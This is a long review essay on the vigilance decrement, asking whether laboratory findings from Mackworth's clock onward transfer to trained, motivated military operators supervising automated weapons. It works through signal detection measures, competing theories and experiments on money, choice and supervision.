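# Whether the laboratory vigilance decrement applies to motivated military operators

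## What the vigilance decrement is and how it is measured

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people monitoring for rare events to miss more of them, or respond more slowly, as the task goes on. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar observers on submarine patrol missed more as a flight wore on. Most of what they have learned comes from laboratory tasks in which a volunteer sits alone and watches a simple display. Many jobs are outwardly similar, including baggage screening, sentry duty and the supervision of automated machinery, some of which carries weapons. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, a weapon can act unless a supervisor stops it, so the supervisor's contribution depends on noticing the rare case in which the machine is wrong.

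Suppose an operator with years of training is supervising an air-defence system in the third hour of a shift when it labels a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. Would the operator miss the error, as a student volunteer might miss a signal after forty minutes in a laboratory booth? The operator knows the equipment, has colleagues nearby and is strongly motivated not to fail. These advantages may prevent the decline in detection or only make it smaller.

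It is easy to confuse a failure of detection with a vigilance decrement. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research for Sandia National Laboratories, lists the shooting in a table of real-world vigilance failures and attributes it partly to a display cluttered with false tracks. The account describes a failure of detection but doesn't link it to how long the crew had been watching, and a cluttered display can cause such a failure in the first minute.

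### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist commissioned by the Royal Air Force, simplified the radar observer's job into a task he could control. Volunteers watched a black pointer on a clock face with no numbers or scale marks. The pointer moved 0.3 inches along the circumference once a second. Occasionally it made a double jump of 0.6 inches, and the volunteer had to press a key. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred steps. The full session lasted two hours.

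Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more gradually until the end of the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the early drop in accuracy at about 10 percent.

Mackworth also varied the conditions, and some of the variations bear on motivation, with mixed results. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Another group had to watch the clock while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but their detections rose steeply after the single call, an hour in, urged them to try harder. Another group had a second board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and they were told to be on high alert and expect more signals then. Shalev reports that this made no difference.

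Warren Teichner, a psychologist working under a US Navy contract, plotted 37 visual studies on one graph to find out how typical the clock was. He saw no clear pattern until he grouped the studies by how well people detected the signal at the start. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) reports that the grouped studies formed a family of similar curves, with detection falling by about 10 percentage points on average. Half of that loss came within the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by about 35 minutes. Reviewers still quote much the same timing from his 1974 article.

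The 10-point figure is rough. Hardly any of the studies had properly measured detection before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level and drew his curves by eye. Using the best of several noisy scores as a baseline creates some apparent decline even when detection is steady. On the other hand, many studies reported scores only in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides a fast early fall. Results also varied widely, with about as many studies above the average as below it. Losses were greatest where the eyes had to keep moving or readjusting, as in following a sweeping clock hand, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to visual fatigue. He left the sweeping-hand studies out of the main curves because their losses were so large, although he thought such tasks were probably closer to practical work.

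If the curve holds for an operator at a console, most of the loss due to time on task, meaning the time since the watch began, would occur within the first hour. Real shifts add lost sleep and the low point of the night, so an operator who performs worse in the third hour may be suffering from those instead. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) also caution in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the steep fall followed by a plateau describes groups, and that individuals seldom follow it closely.

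Mackworth's set-up became the template for laboratory studies, which, according to See, usually share four features. The task is continuous and lasts at least 30 minutes. The signals are weak, but people can perceive them clearly when alerted to them. They come rarely and without warning. Finally, nothing the watcher does affects whether or when another signal appears. This last condition fits military work poorly, because an operator who challenges an aircraft or halts an engagement usually changes what happens next.

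*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment with 64 Cincinnati undergraduates, who took part to satisfy a course requirement. Each sat alone in a soundproof chamber about two metres square, lit by a 25-watt bulb, and played the part of a quality inspector in an electronics factory. Three dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, 20 times a minute. In one flash out of 20, an outer dot was half a centimetre too far from the centre, which was the signal that a part was damaged. The students had eight minutes of practice and handed over their watches and phones. The session lasted 50 minutes, but they knew only that it would not exceed 90.

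### What a fall in detections can mean

When detections fall from 85 percent to 70 percent, the watcher may have become worse at seeing signals, or may see them as well as before but want more evidence before pressing the key. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations by counting both missed signals and false alarms.

A watcher scores a hit by reporting a signal that is present, a miss by failing to report it, and a false alarm by reporting a signal when there is none. For a person on the loop, the signal is a mistaken engagement. A hit is then a justified intervention, a miss lets the weapon attack the wrong target, and a false alarm stops an attack that should have gone ahead.

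The theory, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set it out, assumes that every event produces some amount of evidence in the watcher's mind. Harmless events produce less on average and signals more, but the two bell curves overlap. The watcher sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and reports whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With curves of equal width, both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

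d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(85%) is about 1.04 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero means no bias for or against reporting a signal, and a positive c means reluctance to report one.

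If a watcher begins with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, the hit rate could drop to 70 percent in at least two ways.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, if the watcher has grown cautious | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, if the watcher discriminates less well | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

In the cautious case false alarms have fallen along with hits. Sensitivity has barely moved, and nearly all of the change is in the criterion. In the other case false alarms have stayed where they were, so the lost hits show up as a real drop in d′. (The value of c rises there too, although the watcher demands exactly as much evidence as before. The midpoint from which c is measured has shifted, because the two curves have moved closer together.)

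Instructions and incentives can shift a watcher's threshold, but they do not by themselves restore lost sensitivity. Suppose a commander tells both watchers to report doubtful cases until their hit rates return to 85 percent. The cautious watcher would then raise false alarms on about 6 percent of harmless events, and the one who has lost sensitivity would do so on about 13 percent.

The measures are least reliable in the kind of task that needs them, because most watchers make very few false alarms. In the Cincinnati booth, a ten-minute period held 190 harmless events. Going from one false alarm to two in that period changes d′ by about 0.25, more than twice the change in the cautious case above. With no false alarms, the formula has no finite answer, and researchers must apply a correction. Watchers who start with almost no false alarms also cannot make noticeably fewer, so growing more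 cautious lowers only their hits, which Skinner and Giesbrecht point out looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Teichner considered the problem serious enough to leave these measures out of his analysis.

Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when telling a signal from a non-signal loads memory and events arrive rapidly. A task loads memory if the watcher has to compare each event with a remembered standard, and "rapidly" meant roughly one event every two and a half seconds or faster. Unless both conditions are met, the decrement reflects a change in the response criterion.

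Parasuraman's first experiment, described in Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), used sounds. In one task, every event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone inside the burst, so listeners could judge each event on its own. In the other, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Parasuraman ran each task at 15 and at 30 events a minute, for three 15-minute blocks, and asked for a confidence rating on every event, which gives a firmer estimate of sensitivity than key presses alone. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of task and rate, but sensitivity fell only in the louder-tone task at the fast rate. In a second experiment, with lights, sensitivity again fell only when the watcher had to remember the standard.

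The rule's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since some fast tasks that load memory showed no loss of sensitivity. Researchers have since disputed how often sensitivity truly falls. The rule is still useful for sorting jobs. A supervisor who checks a few alerts an hour, each with its evidence on the screen, falls outside it, so any decline in performance should mostly reflect a growing reluctance to intervene. A supervisor who must remember the normal pattern of a busy airspace while tracks update every second or two seems much more likely to lose sensitivity.

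### Why watchers decline

The measures d′ and c describe what changed, but not why. The two main types of explanation lead to nearly opposite predictions for a motivated operator.

Resource theory holds that watching is hard work. Attention draws on limited resources, and a vigil uses them faster than they recover, so performance drops. On this view, motivated operators may start at a higher level and keep going through effort, but their performance can still decline because that effort runs down. Rest should help, as should a display that makes each judgement easier. In her 2014 review, See judged that this theory had the broadest support but conceded that the physical basis of the "resources" was unclear.

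The other family of explanations attributes the decrement to too little stimulation. The task is dull, so the watcher slips into routine or starts thinking about something else. If that is right, an operator who finds the work absorbing, or who fears the consequences of a miss, should show little decrement. But military duty is not always absorbing. According to See, sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks at a time without detecting anything significant. A supervisor whose weapon system has made no mistake for months may be in much the same position.

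Grier and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. Half of their students pressed a key for each damaged part, as is usual. The other half pressed for every good part and held back for the damaged ones, a version that other researchers had designed to lull people into mindless routine. Performance declined in both groups, more steeply in the first. Both groups rated the mental workload near the upper end of a standard scale, far above the ratings from a separate group who sorted playing cards, and worry and distress were also higher than among the card sorters. If mindlessness were the cause of the decline, the second group should have found the work undemanding.

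This shows that keeping watch feels hard, which matters because commanders may mistake a quiet shift for an easy one. It is weaker evidence about why people miss signals. A bored person who has to keep forcing their attention back to the screen might also call the task demanding. The students' engagement after the watch was lower than the card sorters', as the boredom account would predict.

That account also has direct evidence: people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they perform better when the task is more varied or engaging. One study found a pronounced decline under a low mental load and under a high one but not under a moderate one, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that the result does not always replicate. They also describe a compromise, the opportunity-cost model, in which people continually weigh, mostly without awareness, what they gain by staying on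 the task against what else they could be doing, rather than running out of attention. On this model, high stakes would protect an operator's performance for as long as they still felt real, but that feeling might not last through a third uneventful hour.

Another explanation fits neither family and seems especially relevant to trained people. Laboratory practice sessions usually contain far more signals than the watch that follows, so volunteers start out expecting too many and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies in which this adjustment accounted for much of the volunteers' growing caution. An experienced operator already knows that almost every alert is routine and might show no decline at all, because they would start the watch with the strict criterion that a student volunteer takes half an hour to reach.

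### Decline, size of decline and overall detection

A finding that operators do not decline does not necessarily mean that they detect well. A watcher who catches 95 percent of signals in the first half-hour and 85 percent from then on shows a textbook vigilance decrement, while one who catches 60 percent throughout shows none but misses far more signals. Whether detection declines, how much it declines, and what share of signals is caught over the whole watch (the overall detection level) are separate questions.

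Some studies have found people who perform like the second watcher. Teichner could find only two usable sets of data from simulated radar, and neither showed any decline with time, but in one of them people detected only 30 to 39 percent of the signals to begin with. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their detection was far from perfect throughout but showed little or no decrement.

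Whether performance appears to decline can also depend on what the experimenter measures. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* reports that, in a simulated air traffic control task for the US Federal Aviation Administration, detection slowed progressively when the display held 16 targets, mainly because very long delays became more frequent. It reports no decline at the two lower densities. Slower detection matters when an operator has only seconds to stop a missile, because they can detect the signal and still be too late.

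A laboratory result "transfers" if it holds in another setting. It can transfer in direction, in size, or in both. If air-defence crews lost 3 percentage points over a watch where students lose 10, the decline would have transferred in direction but not in size. Neither figure would measure how many mistaken engagements the crews had let through in their first ten minutes.

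## The case that the laboratory exaggerates the decline

Since at least 1960, some researchers have doubted that the laboratory decline says much about real watches. See counts Teichner among these critics, although his curve supplies the usual figure for the decline. Their case rests on three premises:

- Laboratory tasks differ from real watches in identifiable ways.
- Those differences cause the decline, or most of it.
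- People on real watches decline little or not at all.

Elliott (1960) and Kibler (1965) argued that laboratory tasks are unlike operational ones. See, who generally defends the laboratory, describes the mismatch in some detail. Wartime radar gave faint, brief signals, and experimenters went on imitating them long after the equipment had improved. A laboratory volunteer usually watches one source for one kind of target, against a plain background, and responds by pressing a key. A baggage screener searches cluttered images for many kinds of target and has to deal with a weapon after spotting it.

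Smith and Lucaccini (1969) looked for a parallel to the laboratory decline in industrial and military settings, found little or no evidence of one, and pointed to motivation as a reason. Their finding depends on the quality of the field records, however. A missed signal on a real watch often leaves no record, so researchers can't calculate a detection rate unless they plant signals or record every signal that appears. Without those measures, a decline could easily go unnoticed.

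In 1987 Mackie complained that the laboratory tasks were esoteric, the watches short and the rooms sterile. These faults are a good reason to distrust the laboratory estimate of the decline, though the true decline could be larger or smaller. An odd task might produce a decline that a familiar one would not, but a short watch would hide any loss that sets in later. A quiet booth also lacks the heat and noise of an armoured vehicle, which might make the decline worse.

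Adams, writing in the same year, separated the claim that the real world contains few troublesome decrements from the claim that simple tasks generalize poorly. Either could be true without the other. Real operators might decline badly for reasons that are absent from a task with three dots on a screen. Or simple tasks might predict performance very well in jobs with faint, rapid signals, but few such jobs may exist.

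### Does enforced monitoring create the effect?

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, went further and asked to what extent laboratories create the psychological processes researchers identify in them. The watcher has not chosen to watch the display and is required to keep attending to it by someone else, whom Hancock calls the external arbiter. Detection then falls. Hancock thinks the fall is better understood as an appropriate adjustment to poor conditions the watcher has to endure than as a loss of capacity, which is how researchers usually describe it. He therefore inverts the curve and calls it an "invigilant" increment, a growth in not watching. He compares the effect to iatrogenic disease, meaning illness caused by medical treatment, and makes designers responsible for the remedy.

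This cause seems to be at least as strong in a military watch. Superiors assign the watch and set its length, and the operator rarely chooses the display. A student in the Cincinnati booth could have walked out and lost some course credit, whereas a sentry who leaves a post can face punishment. By Hancock's reasoning, operators would escape the effect only to the extent that they control their own monitoring, for instance by choosing which tracks to investigate or when to swap roles. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that soldiers are immune. It supports a different criticism of the vigilance tradition, that the job is to blame rather than the person.

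The wartime radar patrols that prompted Mackworth's research also suggest that the effect is not a laboratory artifact. The observers' detection declined despite apparently high motivation, as See stresses. But conditions on the patrols were not controlled, and the observers may have been tired as well as inattentive.

If watchers adjust their effort to what the situation merits, as Hancock argues, then raising the stakes should change how much effort they make. Higher stakes should help much less if watchers have run out of some mental resource.

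*American Psychologist*, which had published Hancock's article, carried an exchange about it in January 2014, including *Finding Vigilance Through Complex Explanations for Complex Phenomena* (2014). Hancock did not conclude that the problem would go away outside the laboratory. In *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, Hancock (2017) called vigilance "alive and growing in importance" and expected it to become more critical as automation spread.

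### The defence of the laboratory

See's 2014 review replies most directly to the critics. She concluded that studies with more complex and realistic displays had so far shown no significant departure from the traditional findings. Of the four such studies she describes, some support her conclusion better than others.

Head and Helton (2012) replaced the usual simple targets with forest and urban scenes. Detections still fell and responses still slowed, which is good evidence that simple stimuli are not the only cause of the decline. Three other studies give less direct evidence. Donald and Donald (2011) had 42 working CCTV operators watch 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third, but people can lose concentration without missing a target. Van Leeuwen and colleagues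 (2013) put 30 ships' officers through eight days of four-hour watches in a bridge simulator. At the end of each watch, the officers were slower and had more lapses on a separate vigilance test, which doesn't show whether they had missed any ships during the watch. A study at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, found a decline only on the midnight shift, so critics of the laboratory research could cite it just as easily.

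These results, as See reports them, mostly suggest that operators' performance also declines. None of them compares the size of that decline with the decline students show on a simple task, so they don't establish whether the laboratory exaggerates it.

See's evidence also includes studies of soldiers on simulated sentry duty, whose results she says match the traditional ones. Many of those studies changed the watcher and the setting but copied the intervals between targets exactly from Mackworth's clock, and that timing is one of the things the critics object to.

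Her remaining evidence comes from industrial inspection, where a 1986 review by Drury and Wang found that the effects of defect rate, defect type and product complexity generalized well from the laboratory to factories. This suggests that laboratory studies can help show whether factory inspectors miss more defects when defects are rarer. It is weaker evidence about time on task, because factors such as defect rate could affect students in the laboratory and inspectors in factories in the same way even if only the students' performance declined over the session.

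A more theoretical defence is that basic laws generalize better than simulations do. The results of simulating one radar console apply to that console, and may no longer be useful once the navy replaces it. A law relating detection to event rate or memory load should apply wherever those conditions occur. See cites an early version of this idea from Jerison and Pickett (1963), who thought applying laboratory data to the field required an adequate theory.

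The field has no complete theory of the vigilance decrement. See counts a dozen major theories and finds none that accounts for all the data. Parasuraman's rule about memory load and event rate is probably the closest to a usable law, but it predicts when sensitivity may fall, not how many signals a particular crew will miss. Even to make that prediction, someone has to establish which conditions the real job contains.

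### Checking the resemblance

A review of driving research shows how rarely experimenters record those conditions. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, drew 18 features of the classic task from the most cited vigilance publication of each decade. These included an isolated watcher, rare signals, frequent non-signals that resemble them and a lack of feedback. They checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list. In 39 tasks, both the signal and the response belonged to ordinary driving, as when a driver corrects a drift out of lane. The other 30 included something foreign to driving, such as pressing a button on hearing a tone.

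| Share of the 18 classic features | Driving tasks | Non-driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 36% | 64% |
| Absent | 18% | 23% |
| Not reported | 46% | 13% |

Even the four driving tasks closest to the classic pattern had only 12 of the 18 features. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that what driving researchers were testing overlapped little with the well-known decrement, and that lessons from the classic work might not readily apply.

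The table supports a more cautious reading, because unreported features make up the largest share for the driving tasks. Among the features that the publications did specify, about two-thirds were present in the driving tasks and about three-quarters in the others, a much smaller gap. For 31 of the 39 driving tasks, the publication did not even give the rate of signals. The audit shows that researchers often called driving a vigilance task without establishing that it was one, but not that driving is unlike the clock test.

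Of the 21 driving tasks that could be classified on this point, 20 did not require people to compare successive events with a remembered standard. For example, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is visible against the pavement. By Parasuraman's rule, drivers in such tasks should keep their sensitivity, and any drop in detection should have another cause.

Supervising an air-defence system would match only some of the conditions on the list. The signals are rare and unpredictable, the watch is long, and the supervisor may never get feedback on misses. But the supervisor is often not alone, and a mistaken classification may stay on the screen for longer than a fifth of a second. Whether it resembles the correct classifications around it depends on the display.

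### Whether sensitivity really falls

The critics' case also depends on what declines in the laboratory. Experienced operators may already be as cautious as volunteers become during a session, but it is less clear that experience protects against a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that the evidence for falling sensitivity was extremely weak. They said that most modern tasks produce too few false alarms, which can make growing caution look like lost sensitivity. To demonstrate the problem, they designed an online task that would produce more. Volunteers saw 500 words, one every 1.3 seconds, and responded to those naming four-legged animals. In the standard version, the other words were ones like "apple" and "phone". In a second version, a tenth of all the words were lures that named animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster".

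The researchers found the usual loss of sensitivity when they counted false alarms to every kind of word. When they counted only false alarms to lures, they found that people had become more cautious but could still tell signals from lures as well as before.

An invented example shows how the same person can produce both results. Suppose a watcher reports 90 percent of the four-legged animals and 30 percent of the lures at the start, then 80 percent and 17 percent at the end. Measured against the lures, d′ is about 1.8 both times, so the watcher has only become more cautious. Suppose the same watcher is also measured against 80 ordinary words and makes no false alarms in either period. A common correction counts zero as half a false alarm, and d′ then appears to drop from about 3.8 to 3.3.

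Fraulini, Gabriella Hancock and colleagues (2017) rejected this account in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They pointed to a 1995 meta-analysis by See and others, in which 42 studies showed a substantial and consistent loss of sensitivity. They also argued that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of both sensitivity and the response criterion, so it can't justify dismissing only one of them.

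Fraulini and colleagues' most specific objection was that Thomson's team had based its conclusion on one measure of sensitivity when there were three to consider. A watcher sorting ordinary words, lures and signals may use one threshold to separate ordinary words from lures and another to separate lures from signals. Fraulini and colleagues also doubted that a 12-minute word task, done online wherever the volunteer liked, could settle a question about long sensory watches. They cited, as independent support for resource theory, studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more when the task loaded memory.

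The objection about the lures is fair. The meta-analysis is less decisive than it sounds, because if many of the 42 studies had very few false alarms, pooling them would repeat the bias. The blood-flow results show that something physical changes during a watch, but not that the change causes the misses. Fraulini and colleagues conceded that watchers become more cautious and that this may contribute to the decrement, but whether sensitivity also falls remained in dispute.

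Fraulini and the same four colleagues then repeated the word task in a laboratory, with 130 Florida undergraduates in private cubicles (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). They reproduced Thomson's results with some signal-detection measures, including the corrected ones that Thomson's team had proposed, but not with the traditional ones. The lures, which Thomson's team had meant only to raise false alarms, also lowered the number of real signals that people caught. Claypoole and colleagues took this as a hint that both sensitivity and caution were changing. Because the result depends on which formula the researcher picks, it is weak evidence for either side.

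More recent studies avoid the problem by varying signal strength. Researchers plot the share of events that people report against signal strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. Growing caution shifts the curve sideways, while a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses, in which the response no longer depends on the display, lower the top of the curve because people miss even obvious signals.

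Gyles, Yamani and McCarley review this work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* and conclude that growing caution explains most of the fall in detections, while losses of sensitivity are possible but less common. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, identifies caution and lapses as the general causes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people at 40 events a minute, in conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, and found decisive evidence against one. It also traced an earlier report of lost sensitivity to a badly specified model.

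In their own experiment, Gyles and colleagues used a task closer to reading instruments. Every 1.5 seconds, people saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the set came from a normal source or from one with a different average. Between the first and last four-minute blocks, people lapsed more often and, when they did, guessed "signal" less often. But their estimates of the average also became more precise. These effects partly cancelled out, and overall performance hardly changed.

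This evidence supports the critics on an important point, because if most of the laboratory decline is growing caution about reporting signals, it should be smaller in experienced operators. Lapses of attention are more worrying, because an instruction to report doubtful cases does not help someone who has stopped taking in the display. When a weapon will attack unless a supervisor stops it, a supervisor who lapses has in effect approved the attack.

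### The claim that perfect attention is impossible

Two recent papers argue that some decline or lapsing is unavoidable. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary without new data, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle, whatever a person's training or motivation. They point out that attention strengthens and weakens several times a second, that the brain networks behind mind-wandering also support memory and problem-solving, and that people continually weigh the task against other uses of their attention. They discuss US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers, who can perform well for longer than is typical, as an apparent exception, but argue that elite performers still fluctuate and decline when researchers examine them closely.

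The claim is probably true, but it rebuts few of the critics, because their case doesn't require operators to be perfect. If a person's attention flickers several times a second, it may flicker just as much in the first minute as in the third hour, which would produce lapses but no vigilance decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall also accept that individual differences affect how fast and how far attention declines, so the attention of well-chosen, well-trained operators could decline much less than that of students.

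In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) suspect that attention has hard biological limits but call this an open empirical question. They acknowledge Mackie's argument, and they accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate and that motivation has a real but modest effect. Their main evidence is a review of occupational studies, including military ones, in which performance worsened within 5 to 15 minutes and effect sizes often exceeded 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

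That number is a partial eta squared, which measures how consistent a decline is compared with the remaining noise. It doesn't measure how many more signals people miss, so it can be large even when the decline is small. If every operator in a study slipped from 97 percent to 95 percent, it would be close to 1. Sharpe and colleagues read it as showing that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, but partial eta squared leaves out other sources of variation, which include stable differences between people when a study tests the same people repeatedly.

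### Differences that experiments can test

An experimenter can test the critics' objections by changing one feature of the watch and keeping the rest the same. To test the effect of stakes, the experimenter would give two groups the same task and vary only the consequences of a miss, which is roughly what Nachreiner tried. A smaller decline in the group with more to lose would support Smith and Lucaccini. If that group instead detected more signals throughout but declined at the same rate, it would suggest that motivation improves detection without protecting people from the effect of time on task.

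Operators who work together can cross-check one another and keep each other alert, but Sharpe and colleagues warn that each may also assume that someone else, or the machine, will catch an error. They consider it unknown whether a team can make up for its members' limits.

Adams was experimenting with complex displays as early as 1963. In practice, richer displays usually come with real decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them helps. A fair comparison would have to separate the two and keep the signals equally visible, because a realistic display could reduce the decline just by making them easier to see.

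Training is probably the hardest factor to isolate, because operators also differ from students in age, how they were selected and what they expect to see. One way to separate these differences is to give ordinary volunteers several sessions at the true signal rate, with nothing at stake. If their decline largely disappears, much of the operators' apparent advantage could come from knowing how rare signals are.

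## Whether stakes, supervision and teammates prevent the decline

Smith and Lucaccini thought that motivation helped to explain why real watches showed so little decline. Among experiments on motivation, Nachreiner's *Experiments on the validity of vigilance experiments* (1977) may come closest to testing a stake that matters outside the laboratory, because performance reportedly affected participants' job prospects. *The role of choice in vigilance performance* (Dember, Galinsky and Warm, 1992) cites the work for the importance of commitment but does not give its design or detection rates, so the citation alone is not a reason to think that having a job at stake prevents the decline.

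### Money

Experiments with cash are easier to assess. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) showed people photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for city scenes, which made up 90% of the photographs, and not press it for mountain scenes, which made up the rest. Sensitivity usually falls within ten minutes on this task.

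Each participant started with $18. In one version of the task, they lost 25 cents each time they wrongly pressed for a mountain. In the other, mistakes cost nothing until a single mountain with a green border appeared, and pressing for that one lost them the whole $18. The researchers told participants that it could appear at any time, but never showed it in the first ten minutes.

The same team had already found that small, continuous rewards raised performance overall, but the decline was just as steep. That result fits both resource theory and the opportunity-cost model, because the amount still at stake shrinks as the task goes on. With two minutes left, only about 15 mountains remain, worth less than $4 in total, and daydreaming becomes more attractive. By contrast, the looming loss stays at $18 until it arrives. If people run out of a mental resource, their performance should decline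 in both versions, but if they keep reweighing the task against other uses of their attention, it should hold steady under the looming loss.

Esterman and colleagues tested four groups of 18, and each person did two runs.

| First run | Change in d′ per minute | Second run | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | Looming loss | −0.01 |
| Looming loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
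| No money | −0.11 | Looming loss | 0.00 |
| Looming loss | −0.03 | Looming loss | +0.02 |

A fall in sensitivity of 0.08 a minute adds up to a loss of about 0.6 between the first two minutes and the last two, from an overall level of roughly 3. Sensitivity stayed about level in all three groups that faced the looming loss on their second run. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because the group that had small losses on its second run was just as practised and its sensitivity still declined.

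Two groups faced the looming loss on their first run. One declined steeply, while the other showed no reliable decline. On average, their performance fell by about 0.07 a minute, much the same as with 25-cent penalties, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a large stake protects newcomers. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task places extra demands on working memory, and that motivation can prevent the decline only once those demands have eased.

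This pattern is encouraging for trained operators, who have used their equipment for far longer than ten minutes. But the runs were very short, and a mountain appeared about every eight seconds. Esterman and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Hopstaken and others, in which performance fell over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. The participants' pupil responses to each stimulus, which had weakened, also recovered. The participants could evidently still pay attention after two hours, but this doesn't show that offering the same incentive from the start would have prevented the decline.

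### Choice and commitment

Feeling that a task is their own can also motivate people. R. L. Smith suggested in 1966 that the average decline comes from mixing conscientious volunteers with "periodic participators", who attend to the task only intermittently. Dember and colleagues wondered whether volunteers would be more committed to a watch they believed they had chosen.

Researchers tested 80 Cincinnati students, who watched a bar of light flash 40 times a minute for 50 minutes and pressed a key when a flash was shorter than usual. They told half of the students that the task had an easy and a difficult version and asked which they preferred, then ignored their answers and assigned the version at random.

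Detections fell in both groups, but considerably less among the students who thought they had chosen. The two groups' averages over the whole watch did not differ reliably. Small payments had the opposite effect, raising detections overall without changing how fast they declined.

False alarms fell from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent during the watch, with no significant difference between the groups. Dember and colleagues inferred that a sense of choice had helped the students keep telling long flashes from short ones, rather than only making them readier to press the key. That is the more likely explanation, though the test could easily have missed a small difference in false alarms.

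Describing a task as worthwhile seems to do less to prevent the decline. In *Instruction effects on watch keeping in a "simple" vigilance task* (1971), one group heard beforehand that the task would be challenging and another that it would be monotonous. In the second of two experiments, detections declined in both groups and were unaffected by the description.

The effect of choice lends some support to Hancock's argument about enforced monitoring, which implies that military operators would be at a disadvantage. But the students' choice was a single question with no practical consequence. A commander could easily offer a similar choice, such as which sector to monitor first.

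### Pay and supervision at Fort Bliss

The most extensive set of motivational experiments used soldiers. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit in turn, so that a spot of light seemed to move around the circle 12 times a minute. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. Depending on the experiment, this happened between 6 and 24 times an hour, or once in every 600 to 2,400 lamps, which made signals much rarer than on Mackworth's clock.

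In the experiment on money, 20 trainees kept watch for an hour with 12 signals, earning 20 cents for each signal they caught and losing 20 cents for each one they missed. Another 20 did the same watch unpaid. The paid group caught significantly more signals in the first 20 minutes but no more in the remaining 40. After a rest, both groups watched for another 90 minutes without pay. They began level, but in the last hour the previously paid trainees did significantly worse than those who had never been paid. Bergum and Lehr concluded that withdrawing a reward can leave people less motivated than if they had never received it.

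Even the early advantage is hard to interpret. Each 20-minute period contained only four signals, and the scheme did not penalize false alarms, so a trainee could only gain by pressing the key whenever in doubt. Bergum and Lehr reported correct detections but not false alarms, so the paid trainees may have started with a looser response criterion rather than better attention. In a later experiment by See, a points scheme that rewarded hits heavily and barely penalized false alarms increased both. The 20-cent scheme also had the weakness that Esterman and colleagues later identified, because the sum still to be won shrank with every signal.

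Supervision had a larger and more lasting effect. Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit them occasionally during a 135-minute watch. Each trainee received about four visits, during which the visitor watched, pointed out any missed signals and otherwise said little. Supervised trainees caught more signals than unsupervised ones in every part of the watch, but their detections still fell between the first and second periods. The unsupervised group's detections kept falling for longer, though the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The visitor's rank made no significant difference.

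Bergum and Lehr calculated that the supervised trainees made about 36 percent as many errors as the unsupervised ones. They compared this with 41 percent in an earlier study by Fraser, in which the experimenter stayed in the room, and 69 percent in their own experiment on pairs of trainees. They suggested that these arrangements differed in how threatening the other person was. Dember and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Putz in which observation through closed-circuit television or a one-way window also improved performance, so the observer may not need to be in the room.

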